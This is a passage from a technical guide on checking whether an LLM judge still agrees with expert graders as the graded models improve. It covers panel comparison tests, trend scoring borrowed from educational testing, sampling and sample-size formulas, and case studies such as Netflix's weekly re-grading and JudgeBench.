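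About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the team divided them well. Many items with a few raters each worked best for measuring accuracy against the majority vote, while fewer items with many raters worked better for measuring the whole spread of opinion. So the figure of ten applies mainly to questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a joke is offensive. A handful of experts can settle a factual question, such as whether a tax deadline is correct, if they check it.

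Having a few experts grade each output can remove much of the error in the reference. In the earlier example of experts who misgrade 5% of outputs, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 0.7% and would raise a perfect judge's measured specificity from 68% to 94%. This works only if the experts make their mistakes independently.

For pass/fail grades, two experts can grade every output and a third can grade only those on which they differ. This gives the same majority grade as having all three grade everything, because a third vote can't change the majority when the first two agree. At a 5% error rate, the first two differ on about one output in ten, so each output needs an average of 2.1 grades instead of three. The third expert shouldn't know that the output is disputed. Three experts should still grade one shared subset in full, because the tests that compare a judge with a panel need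 it.

### Comparing the judge with a panel

Expert-expert agreement is a useful benchmark for a judge, but a judge can exceed it. In the adjudication example, the experts agree with one another on 82% of outputs, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. To decide whether a judge is good enough, it helps to ask whether it represents the panel as well as one of its members does.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a statistical procedure. It requires at least three human graders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 outputs:

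1. Set one expert aside. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same grade as the judge, and the share who gave the same grade as the absent expert. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining experts' scores instead.
2. Count the outputs on which the judge matches the remaining experts at least as well as the absent expert does, and the outputs on which the absent expert matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count for both.
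3. Test whether the judge's share of outputs is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for each expert, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

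In an invented example with 100 outputs, the judge does better than the absent expert on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge does at least as well as the expert on 80% of outputs, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.007) but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.20), so the choice of allowance can decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest the largest allowance when the graders are experts, on the grounds that experts are expensive and their grades are reliable. A team that uses the judge for high-stakes decisions could reasonably choose a smaller allowance, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

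If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the judge or the non-experts match the expert's grades more closely. The judge can easily pass this test if the non-experts are weak, so the team should report who the non-experts were and how well they agreed.

For comparisons between rounds, the judge's share averaged over all experts is more informative than a pass or fail. However, a judge that hardly discriminates can still get a high share when nearly all outputs are good, and this weakness matters more as the graded models improve. In the SummEval summaries, human graders gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B's scores across all aspects had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores, but its average share on consistency was 0.87, while the other models were around 0.45. It did well because it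 also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the measure that gives rare grades more weight.

When different experts have graded different outputs, researchers can instead use a later version of the test by Omar and colleagues. It repeatedly draws a sample of outputs and three human grades for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's grade. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to about 0.56. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human graders passed, as did fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones.

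Recent models pass this test on some tasks and fail badly on others. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge. The higher figure overstates what a team could expect, since the team would have to know the best method in advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. But on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90, replacing one person with any of the judges reduced agreement to 0.61 or less.

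*Judge's Verdict* uses a simpler human-likeness score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the experts − average kappa between experts) / standard deviation of the kappas between experts

A judge counts as human-like if its score is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if its score is above 1. Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. According to the paper, super-consistency could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases.

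With three experts, the standard deviation comes from only three numbers, so the score is unstable. If the kappas between experts are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, a judge with a kappa of 0.72 scores −0.7 and passes. If they are 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, the same judge scores −3.7 and fails, although the experts' average is still 0.75. The published scores also don't follow from the stated human average of 0.801, since Llama 3.1 70B has a lower kappa, 0.798, but a score of +0.61. According to the paper, the human average varies with the judge in the group, which makes the scores harder to compare. It is safer to report the kappas themselves.

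### When the experts struggle with strong outputs

Agreement between the judge and the experts can fall because the experts grade less accurately, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, and that all graders make mistakes independently and are as likely to mark a correct answer wrong as to mark a wrong answer correct. Suppose also that the judge is right 90% of the time on both an older and a newer model, but the experts find the newer model's answers harder to grade.

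| Graded model | Each expert is right | Judge-expert agreement | Judge-expert kappa | Expert-expert kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 95% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Newer | 80% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Judge-expert kappa falls by a third even though the judge is as accurate as before. The last column reveals the cause, because the experts now agree with one another even less than with the judge. Under these assumptions, we can correct for the experts' errors:

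corrected kappa = judge-expert kappa / √(expert-expert kappa)

The result is 0.80 for both models. With real data the assumptions hold only roughly, so the corrected figure can help diagnose a problem but should not replace the original. If the corrected figure stays level while both kappas fall, the team should examine the reference before attributing the fall to the judge.

Disagreement among experts also distorts the formal tests. The version by Omar and colleagues allows a larger drop in agreement when humans agree less. The allowed drop is 0.02 when human agreement is 0.80 and 0.07 when it is 0.30. In their simulations, a judge answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The original test usually becomes harder to pass when experts disagree, because it is unclear whether the judge or the left-out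 expert is closer to the others. A judge could therefore pass one test and fail the other because the experts disagreed more.

Low agreement is already common when people compare generated outputs. In the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, human agreement on preferences was 0.28 for one set of text answers, 0.12 for images and 0.04 for videos. These figures show that a panel may agree very little when a task has no clear criteria. They aren't evidence that stronger models cause experts to disagree, because the preferences are largely matters of taste.

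Errors that all the experts miss are harder to deal with, because agreement among the experts stays high. If ten of 100 answers contain the same kind of subtle mistake and every expert passes them, a judge that catches all ten appears ten points too strict, while a judge that misses them all appears perfect. Adding experts with the same training won't help, and neither will the corrected kappa. Finding out which judge is right requires evidence from outside the panel.

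### Helping experts grade difficult work

The simplest remedy is to give experts more time. An expert with ten minutes for a long legal memo will probably check its style and conclusion, while one with two hours can read the cases it cites. But extra time doesn't help experts who lack the necessary knowledge, and it can make grading rounds hard to compare. If experts get two hours for the newest model's outputs but had ten minutes for the older ones, the extra time alone will lead them to find more errors in the new outputs.

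Tools such as search, calculators and code execution let experts check facts they would otherwise take on trust. An AI assistant is riskier because, if it comes from the same model family as the judge, the two may miss the same errors. The expert's grade would then move closer to the judge's, much as it would if the expert could see the judge's score.

Written justifications help the adjudicator tell a factual objection from a difference in taste. When a dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote that a claim about carbohydrates was misleading, another expert could check that claim. But experts can't write about an error they haven't noticed, and a confident explanation may sway an adjudicator who knows less about the point.

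Splitting an answer into smaller claims makes each grade easier to verify and shows where a judge fails. Calderon and colleagues found that all the models they tested on images of skin lesions passed on color features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single overall grade would have hidden. However, an answer can omit the most important fact even if every claim in it is true, so someone still has to grade the whole answer.

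Verified outcomes provide the strongest check because they don't depend on the panel's opinion. Omar and colleagues had one such dataset, made up of small photographs whose correct labels were known independently of the graders. The average human grader labeled 94% of them correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as that grader, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports using panels on clear questions, but it is much harder to settle whether a treatment plan is good than what object a photograph shows. For professional work, outcomes may be known only years later or only for advice that someone followed, and good advice can still turn out badly.

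The team can get a faster answer by planting errors. It takes outputs that experts have carefully verified, inserts a mistake into some of them, and mixes the outputs into the next round without telling the experts which ones they are. The share of planted mistakes that the experts catch directly estimates their own specificity. This estimate is probably too high, since a mistake that a person inserts may be easier to find than one that a strong model makes by itself.

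## Planning re-grading rounds

Expert time is the main cost of a re-grading round, so a team should plan what to grade, how much of it, and when.

### The three parts of a round

The judge, the graded outputs and the experts' standards can each change, so a full round has a part for each.

| Part of the round | Who grades | What the team compares | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Judge | The judge's new and old scores for the same outputs | A judge version change |
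| Fresh sample | Judge and experts | Agreement now and in earlier rounds | A fall in agreement on the newest models' outputs |
| Old outputs, re-graded blind | Experts | New and old expert grades for the same outputs | A change in the experts' standards |

An anchor set alone cannot show whether a judge still agrees with experts as models improve, because it contains no new outputs. If the judge repeats all its old verdicts, agreement on the anchor set stays at, say, 85%, even if the judge agrees with experts on only 50% of a new model's outputs. Re-scoring an anchor set takes no expert time, but steady agreement on it is easy to mistake for evidence that the judge still works on all outputs.

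A team can add each fresh sample to the anchor set after the experts have graded it. This keeps the set more up to date, but it will always be at least one generation of models behind.

The fresh sample measures agreement on new outputs. If that agreement falls, any of the three changes could be the cause, and the other two parts help narrow it down.

The old outputs for re-grading can come from the anchor set, since it already has expert grades. It's best to mix them with the fresh outputs so that experts don't know which are old. Experts may still recognize an old output because they remember it, or because an answer from a 2023 model may be noticeably weaker than the others. Giving it to a different expert solves the memory problem, but then the new grade may differ because the two experts grade differently, not because standards have changed.

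### Re-scoring old papers in educational testing

Testing organizations face a similar problem with the people who grade exams. If this year's raters are stricter than last year's, students will seem to have gotten worse. The usual way to check for this is trend scoring, in which current raters re-score old exams.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US school students, works this way. As NAEP describes it, the scoring system shows current raters a pool of responses from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. NCES's *t statistics*, a page of technical documentation from the National Center for Education Statistics, gives the test:

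t = average of (new score − old score) / (standard deviation of these differences / √number of responses)

If t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, raters stop scoring until their trainer and supervisor have agreed on a plan. Usually the raters discuss some responses or get more training. NCES expects this limit to flag about 15% of comparisons in which nothing is wrong, when the number of responses is large. That is three times the usual 5%, but it seems reasonable because a false alarm only pauses scoring, while a missed change could distort a national trend.

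NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency* also sets limits on agreement. For items with two or three score points, agreement between old and new scores should be within 8 percent of the agreement between raters in the earlier assessment, and kappa should be above 0.7. For items with four to six points, agreement should be within 10 percent and kappa above 0.6.

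Another option is to set a fixed limit on the size of the shift. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the testing organization ETS, describes a program that did this. Each year, the program re-scored 2,000 responses from the previous three years, with at least 25 at each score. Raters received them mixed with current responses and didn't know which were old. Staff flagged a question if the responses with a given original score now averaged more than 0.25 points above or below that score.

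Sample size affects these rules differently. If the differences between old and new scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the NAEP rule flags average shifts as small as 0.075 points with 100 responses and 0.015 points with 2,500. A shift of 0.015 points hardly matters. A fixed limit wouldn't flag such a small shift, but it doesn't account for chance. A team that re-grades old outputs should look at both the size of the shift and its margin of error.

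Experts' grading standards may not change much over time. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary of a 2019 journal article by the scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' scores was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. But a small panel that grades twice a year, with less training and supervision, may be less stable than professional raters.

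Stored grades also need regular review. The program that McCaffrey and colleagues describe reviewed its reference responses every quarter and flagged those on which raters matched the stored score less than 60% of the time. A content expert then checked whether the stored score was correct. Low agreement alone was not enough to remove a response. The same rule makes sense for an anchor set, because dropping every difficult output would make the set easier and raise the judge's agreement.

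Trend scoring tests whether raters still apply the old standard to old papers. An essay-scoring engine also needs a check on new papers, and Texas uses fresh human grades for this. In spring 2024, the state's engine scored 9.7 million answers in school reading and writing tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, human raters received a random sample of about 10% of the answers. They also received answers with unusual features and answers the engine scored with low confidence. The raters did not see the engine's scores.

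The agency compares the engine with the agreement between two humans:

- Exact agreement between engine and humans may be at most 5.25 points lower.
- Quadratic weighted kappa may be at most 0.10 lower.
- The engine's average score may differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

For essays, where the final score is the sum of two ratings, the agency has no comparable human figure and instead requires a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Staff reviewed reports on the engine every day during testing. Contractors retrained the engine on answers from the current test and re-scored everything, so the final scores did not depend on how well the engine had handled earlier years' answers.

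### When to hold a round

The most important reason to hold a round is a new generation of graded models, because new outputs are what cause the judge to stop tracking the experts. Ideally, the experts grade the fresh sample before anyone publishes the new model's score. Version names are a poor guide to what counts as a new generation, since a minor release can bring a large improvement. A more practical rule is to hold a round when the judge scores a model higher than any model whose outputs the experts have graded, because nobody has checked the judge at scores that high.

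Re-grading on a fixed schedule catches changes that nobody announces, such as a provider updating the judge model, users asking different questions, or experts slowly becoming stricter. It also stops a busy team from putting off the round. However, several models may be released between six-monthly rounds, so the schedule works best as a minimum frequency.

When the judge changes, the team should run the old and new versions side by side, while the old one is still available, on the anchor set and the latest fresh sample, which already has expert grades. This kind of check takes the least work because the team needs new expert grades only if newer graded models have appeared since the last round.

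Scores near the top of the scale are a warning sign that takes no extra work to monitor. If the judge gives most outputs 5 out of 5, the graded models may really be that good, or the judge may be missing errors that experts would catch. Only expert grades can show which is true, because the judge's scores look the same in both cases.

A sensible schedule is to re-score the anchor set weekly and grade a fresh sample with each new model generation, or every six months if none appears. The experts can re-grade old outputs during the same rounds.

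### Choosing which outputs to grade

Every round needs a random core, a set of outputs drawn by chance from everything the judge has graded since the last round. Agreement on the random core is an unbiased estimate of agreement on all those outputs. The Texas agency also based its overall verdict on its random sample, and the engine met the limits on every question in that sample. The agency found that the engine did not perform well on the low-confidence answers, as expected given how the system picked them.

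A random core contains few of the outputs that matter most for detecting when the judge stops tracking the experts. These include top-scored outputs, which may contain subtle errors, and contested outputs, on which two runs of the judge or two different judges disagree. The team can grade extra outputs from both groups, but it must then weight the results so that the extra outputs don't distort the overall figure.

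In this invented example, the team grades 200 outputs at random and adds 60 top-scored and 40 contested ones.

| Group | Share of all outputs | Outputs graded | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored | 20% | 100 | 70% |
| Contested, not top-scored | 10% | 60 | 60% |
| All others | 70% | 140 | 90% |

Across the 300 graded outputs, the judge agrees with the experts on 232, or 77%. But a third of the sample is top-scored, compared with a fifth of all outputs. The weighted figure uses each group's true share:

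weighted agreement = 0.20 × 70% + 0.10 × 60% + 0.70 × 90% = 83%

A team that graded a random sample last time and forgot the weights this time would see a false six-point drop. The team can apply the weights only if it recorded each output's group when it drew the sample.

The margin of error also has to take the groups into account. In Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, the problem is a set of papers that one group of raters or an engine has scored, from which someone then selects a sample for other raters. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* shows that reweighting gives the correct average but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests hold. For the weighted agreement, the 95% margin is:

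margin = 1.96 × √(sum over groups of share² × agreement × (1 − agreement) / outputs graded)

In the example, this comes to 4.1 points, about the same as for 300 outputs drawn at random. The margin for top-scored outputs shrinks from about 12 points to 9, because the team graded 100 of them instead of the 60 or so that a random sample would contain. The extra sampling therefore adds almost nothing to the overall margin here. It would add more if the team graded far fewer outputs from the large third group.

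Selecting old outputs by their old grades can also make experts seem more lenient than before when their standard has not changed. Take the earlier case in which 90% of outputs are good and each expert misgrades 5% at random. The team picks 50 outputs that an expert passed and 50 that an expert failed, and gives them to another expert with exactly the same standard. On average, 64 of the 100 will now pass, up from 50, because nearly a third of the old fails were good outputs that the first expert had misgraded, and most of these pass the second time.

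This effect can easily produce false alarms. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated trend scoring under 78,750 combinations of conditions. The usual paired t-test raised far too many false alarms when the sample contained equal numbers of each old score, but it worked properly when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original papers.

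Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the new grades with second grades from the original round, separately for each original score. In the example, a second expert in the original round would have passed 34% of the outputs that the first expert failed. If an expert in the new round also passes about 34% of such outputs, there is no sign of a change in standards. In the simulations, this method had an average false-alarm rate of about 2%, whichever way they drew the sample. The method works only if two experts graded some outputs independently in the original round and the team kept both grades.

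### How many outputs a round needs

The number of outputs depends on the smallest fall in agreement that the team wants to detect. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed, and detects a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. For two random samples of equal size:

outputs per round = 7.85 × [old agreement × (1 − old agreement) + new agreement × (1 − new agreement)] / (old agreement − new agreement)²

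The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen error rate and power. Detecting a fall in agreement from 85% to 75% takes about 250 outputs per round, and detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 900. Because a fall half as large takes nearly four times as many outputs to detect, most teams can detect only large changes from one round to the next.

It makes sense to grade many outputs in the first round, because a small first sample limits what every later round can detect. If the first round covered 100 outputs, even an unlimited second sample would barely reach 80% power to detect a fall in agreement from 85% to 75%, because the first estimate is so uncertain. If it covered 1,000, about 165 outputs would be enough in the second round.

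With 300 outputs and 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. With 60 outputs in a stratum, such as the answers from one model, it is about 9 points. A stratum that small can show that a judge has failed badly on a new model, but not that it has become slightly worse.

By the same formula, detecting a fall in specificity from 80% to 50% takes about 36 rejected outputs per round. If experts accept 90%, the team has to grade about 360 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

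These numbers also assume that the verdicts are independent. With a rubric, one answer can produce ten verdicts, and a judge that misunderstands the answer may get several of them wrong. The effective number of verdicts is:

effective number = total verdicts / [1 + (verdicts per answer − 1) × correlation between errors on the same answer]

With 100 answers, ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 verdicts are worth about 530 independent ones.

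Re-grading the same outputs takes a smaller sample, because differences between the outputs cancel out. The approximate number is:

outputs needed = 7.85 × share of verdicts that change / (net change)²

If a new judge version turns 7% of verdicts from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, agreement falls by 5 points. An anchor set of about 280 outputs is enough to detect this, compared with 900 for two separate samples. Re-grading about 160 old outputs is enough to detect that experts have become stricter if 20% of their grades change, 15% from pass to fail and 5% from fail to pass.

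In a round with 300 fresh outputs and 160 old ones, the experts have 460 outputs to grade. If two experts grade each output and a third grades only the disputed ones, this comes to roughly 970 grades. At ten minutes per grade, the round takes about 160 hours. With 900 fresh outputs, it would take about 370 hours.

### Weekly rounds at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example from Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, for instance because it is a holiday romance similar to one they have already watched. A language-model judge passes or fails each explanation on three required criteria. If an explanation fails, the judge's reason goes back to the writing model, which gets up to three more attempts before the system drops the explanation.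 The system handled hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to check.

Each week, at least three trained raters graded about 300 explanations, and the majority grade served as the reference. The sample had fixed strata for explanations that passed at once, passed after revision, or never passed. The team also sampled more heavily from newer titles, where it expected problems to appear first. Using the same design every week makes the weeks comparable, but without weights, agreement on this sample does not equal agreement on all the explanations.

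Kong and colleagues tracked specificity, sensitivity, and the share of rejected explanations that the judge also rejected for the same reason as the humans. The last of these matters because the writing model uses the judge's reason to revise its text. Instead of a fixed minimum, they used an acceptance band based on the raters:

judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

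One system scores the judge and each rater against the same majority grade, and raises an alert if the judge falls below the limit on any measure. Scoring both the same way is meant to keep a difficult week, when humans also disagree more, from counting against the judge.

The band follows human disagreement somewhat unevenly, because its width depends mostly on how much the raters differ in how often they match the majority. Suppose three raters match the majority on 88%, 90% and 92% of the explanations. The standard deviation is 2 points and the limit is 86%. If the figures are 82%, 90% and 98%, the average is still 90%, but the standard deviation rises to 8 points and the limit drops to 74%. One careless rater can therefore make it much easier for the judge to pass.

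The band can also be too strict, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority and the judge's doesn't. In the earlier example of three experts and an equally accurate judge, the judge matches the majority on 88% of outputs, but each expert matches it on 91%. The test by Calderon and colleagues avoids this by comparing each rater only with the other raters.

This kind of band tests whether the judge is still close to the raters. If the judge and the raters both get worse at grading stronger outputs, the limit falls too, so no alert appears. Teams that use such a band should therefore also record the judge's actual scores each week.

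The judge stayed within the band on every measure in every weekly sample of the five-week test, including on new titles, so the system never triggered a re-tuning of the judge during live use. This is mildly encouraging, but the test was short. If agreement is near 85%, comparing two random samples of 300 can reliably detect only falls of about nine points or more. Pooling three weeks on each side of the comparison would make a fall of five points detectable. The team was also looking for changes in the catalog, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when the writing model becomes much stronger.

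The raters found problems that the agreement measures did not show. Some verdicts depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Comparisons sometimes paired stand-up comedy specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. A team that uses its expert grades only to calculate agreement would miss these problems, so each round should include time to read the outputs and the experts' comments.

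## Comparing agreement on weaker and stronger models

A re-grading round produces one agreement figure for the whole sample. If it is lower than in the last round, the judge may be making more mistakes on the same kind of output, or the sample may contain more outputs of a kind that was always hard to grade. To find out which, the team divides the outputs into subgroups, called strata, and compares agreement between rounds within each one.

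### Ways to divide the outputs

| Strata | Question they answer | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Release generation of the graded model | Has agreement changed from one generation to the next? | Release dates |
| Outside capability score of the graded model | Does agreement fall as models become more capable? | A test score that doesn't come from the judge |
| Whether the judge can solve the task | Does the judge fail because it doesn't know the answer? | The judge's own answers, checked by experts or an answer key |
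| Quality gap between two compared outputs | Does the judge fail mainly when the outputs are similar? | Expert grades or expert win rates |

Release generation is the easiest measure of model strength to record, and it works best when the questions and the judge stay the same. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on a fixed set of questions. Three small judge models from different companies also graded answers by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to all 615 questions, and the choice of judge made little difference to the comparison. But judges that agree with one another can all miss the same errors, so this design also needs expert grades for each generation to detect a decline in agreement with experts.

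Companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones, so models of the same generation can differ widely in ability. Grouping models by a separate capability score, such as accuracy on exam questions with known answers, places a weak new model with older models of similar ability. The exam should resemble the graded tasks, because a model can be excellent at maths and mediocre at legal advice.

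A general capability score may not measure judging ability, so comparing the graded model's score with the judge's may not show whether agreement drops once the graded model is more capable than the judge. *RankJudge* (2026) rates 21 judges on synthetic multi-turn conversations, using the Elo system from chess. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1510, below the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B at 1695 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1959.

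### Tasks the judge cannot solve

A more direct approach is to have the judge attempt each task. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 questions. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them, including one on how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

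Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, they had to pick the correct answer from pairs that contained one correct and one wrong answer. The annotators had already graded each judge's own answers, so the team could split the results by whether the judge had solved the question. These are the kappas for three of the judges:

| Judge | Judge solved the question | No reference answer | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
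|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, each of the five judges agreed much less with the annotators on questions it had failed to solve. Base rates can't explain this, since every pair contained exactly one correct answer. Giving the judges an expert's answer closed most of the gap, which would not have happened if the questions were ambiguous.

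Part of that improvement may simply come from the annotators seeing the same expert answer while grading, so that they and the judge were comparing outputs with the same text. Still, the correctness of the reference seems to matter most. On questions that GPT-4o could solve, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

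To form these strata, the team has the judge answer each question in a separate run, preferably several times, because one correct answer may be luck. Experts need to grade these answers only once, however many models the judge later grades.

As the graded models improve, they correctly answer more of the questions that the judge can't solve, and the judge has trouble telling those correct answers from wrong ones. The share of questions the judge can't solve stays the same if the judge and the questions don't change. It grows when a team replaces easy questions with harder ones, as benchmark designers usually do once models score near the maximum.

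### Hard pairs with known answers

The link between solving and judging also appears in a test that needs no expert graders. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and checked each answer automatically against the known solution. They kept only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models or favor one answer because it came from the judge's own model family.

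Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of pairs correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, 80.9%. Tan and colleagues compare these results with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o therefore did better than that comparison suggests.

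Four models also tried to solve the questions. Overall, three of them were about as accurate at solving as at judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%. But the results differed widely by subject. All four models were 14 to 38 points more accurate at solving than at judging in coding, and 5 to 27 points less accurate in maths. A team that grades code therefore can't assume that a model that can write correct programs will also recognize them.

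Current judges do far better on the same pairs. In the spring 2026 comparison by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 96.4% of the JudgeBench labels, Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6% and GPT-5.4 with 81.2%, although the team had suppressed the built-in reasoning of Gemini and GPT-5.4. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones because the two studies score verdicts differently. GPT-4o got 66.7% in the newer study, ten points more than in the original. But within the newer study, Gemini 3.1 Pro is still about 30 points ahead of GPT-4o.

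This is good evidence that judges have improved at spotting GPT-4o's errors, but it doesn't show that they can spot the errors of 2026 models. Testing that would require new pairs built from those models' answers.

### The gap between two outputs

When a judge compares two outputs, its agreement with humans also depends on how different the outputs are. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models with very different win rates.

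The 70% doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the judge, since people probably also disagree more about close pairs. Each stratum therefore needs its own figure for expert-expert agreement.

A strong and a weak model may give equally good answers to an easy question, so the difference between the expert scores of the two answers measures the quality gap more precisely than the models' win rates do. It's best if one expert's scores define the gap and another expert provides the verdict that the team compares with the judge's. If one person does both, a single careless grade can move a close pair into the wide-gap stratum and make the judge look wrong there.

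### Separating a harder mix from a worse judge

As weak models drop out of use, fewer pairs of answers differ widely in quality, so overall agreement falls even if the judge agrees with experts as often as before on each kind of pair. For example, if a hypothetical judge agrees with experts on 95% of wide-gap pairs and 70% of close pairs, its overall agreement falls toward 70% as close pairs become more common.

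| Graded models | Share of wide-gap pairs | Agreement on wide-gap pairs | Agreement on close pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| Newer, judge does as well on each kind of pair | 20% | 95% | 70% | 75% |
| Newer, judge does worse on close pairs | 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |

Between the top and bottom rows, agreement falls by 18 points. Ten of these come from the mix of pairs and eight from the judge's performance on close pairs. For any number of strata:

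change due to the mix = sum over strata of (new share − old share) × old agreement

change due to the judge = sum over strata of new share × (new agreement − old agreement)

The split depends partly on the choice of mix used to weight the judge's decline. These formulas use the new mix, in which 80% of pairs are close. With the old mix, in which 40% are close, the judge's decline would account for only four points of the drop, and the change in mix would account for the other 14. The new mix is usually the better choice because it reflects the outputs that the judge grades now. For a long series of rounds, reporting agreement at a constant mix is simpler. With half the pairs in each stratum, agreement in the example falls from 82.5% to 77.5%.

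A fall in agreement matters even if it comes entirely from the mix, because at 75% a quarter of the judge's verdicts are wrong, up from 15% at the first check. But the team's next step depends on the cause. The team already knows which pairs cause trouble if the mix is responsible, but if agreement has fallen within a stratum, it has to find out what is new about the outputs.

Tan and colleagues provide real data for this calculation. They built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved more of the original questions than GPT-4o. All five judges they tested did worse on the new pairs. As judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.3% to 44.8% and GPT-4o from 56.6% to 53.9%.

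The new set also had more knowledge questions, 57% instead of 44%. If each judge had kept its original accuracy in every subject, Claude would have scored 63.8% on the new mix and GPT-4o 55.4%. The change in mix therefore explains about half a point of Claude's 19.5-point fall and a little over one point of GPT-4o's 2.7-point fall. Claude's large fall is partly due to the method, which keeps only questions that the answering model sometimes gets wrong. The smaller falls for the other judges are more relevant here, and suggest that a stronger model's errors are somewhat harder to spot.

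### Why the judge's scores must not define the strata

Calling a pair "close" when the judge gives both outputs nearly the same score hides the errors that the team is looking for, although it is convenient because the judge's scores are available for every output.

Suppose experts see a clear difference in 100 pairs from newer models. The judge gives clearly different scores in 80 of them and picks the experts' choice in 76. It gives nearly equal scores in the other 20 and picks the experts' choice in only 10. Its agreement on all 100 of these wide-gap pairs is 86%, down from 95% for older models. But if the judge's scores determine which pairs count as wide-gap, the 20 with nearly equal scores count as close. Agreement on wide-gap pairs is then 76 out of 80, or 95%, and the judge's decline looks like an effect of having more close pairs.

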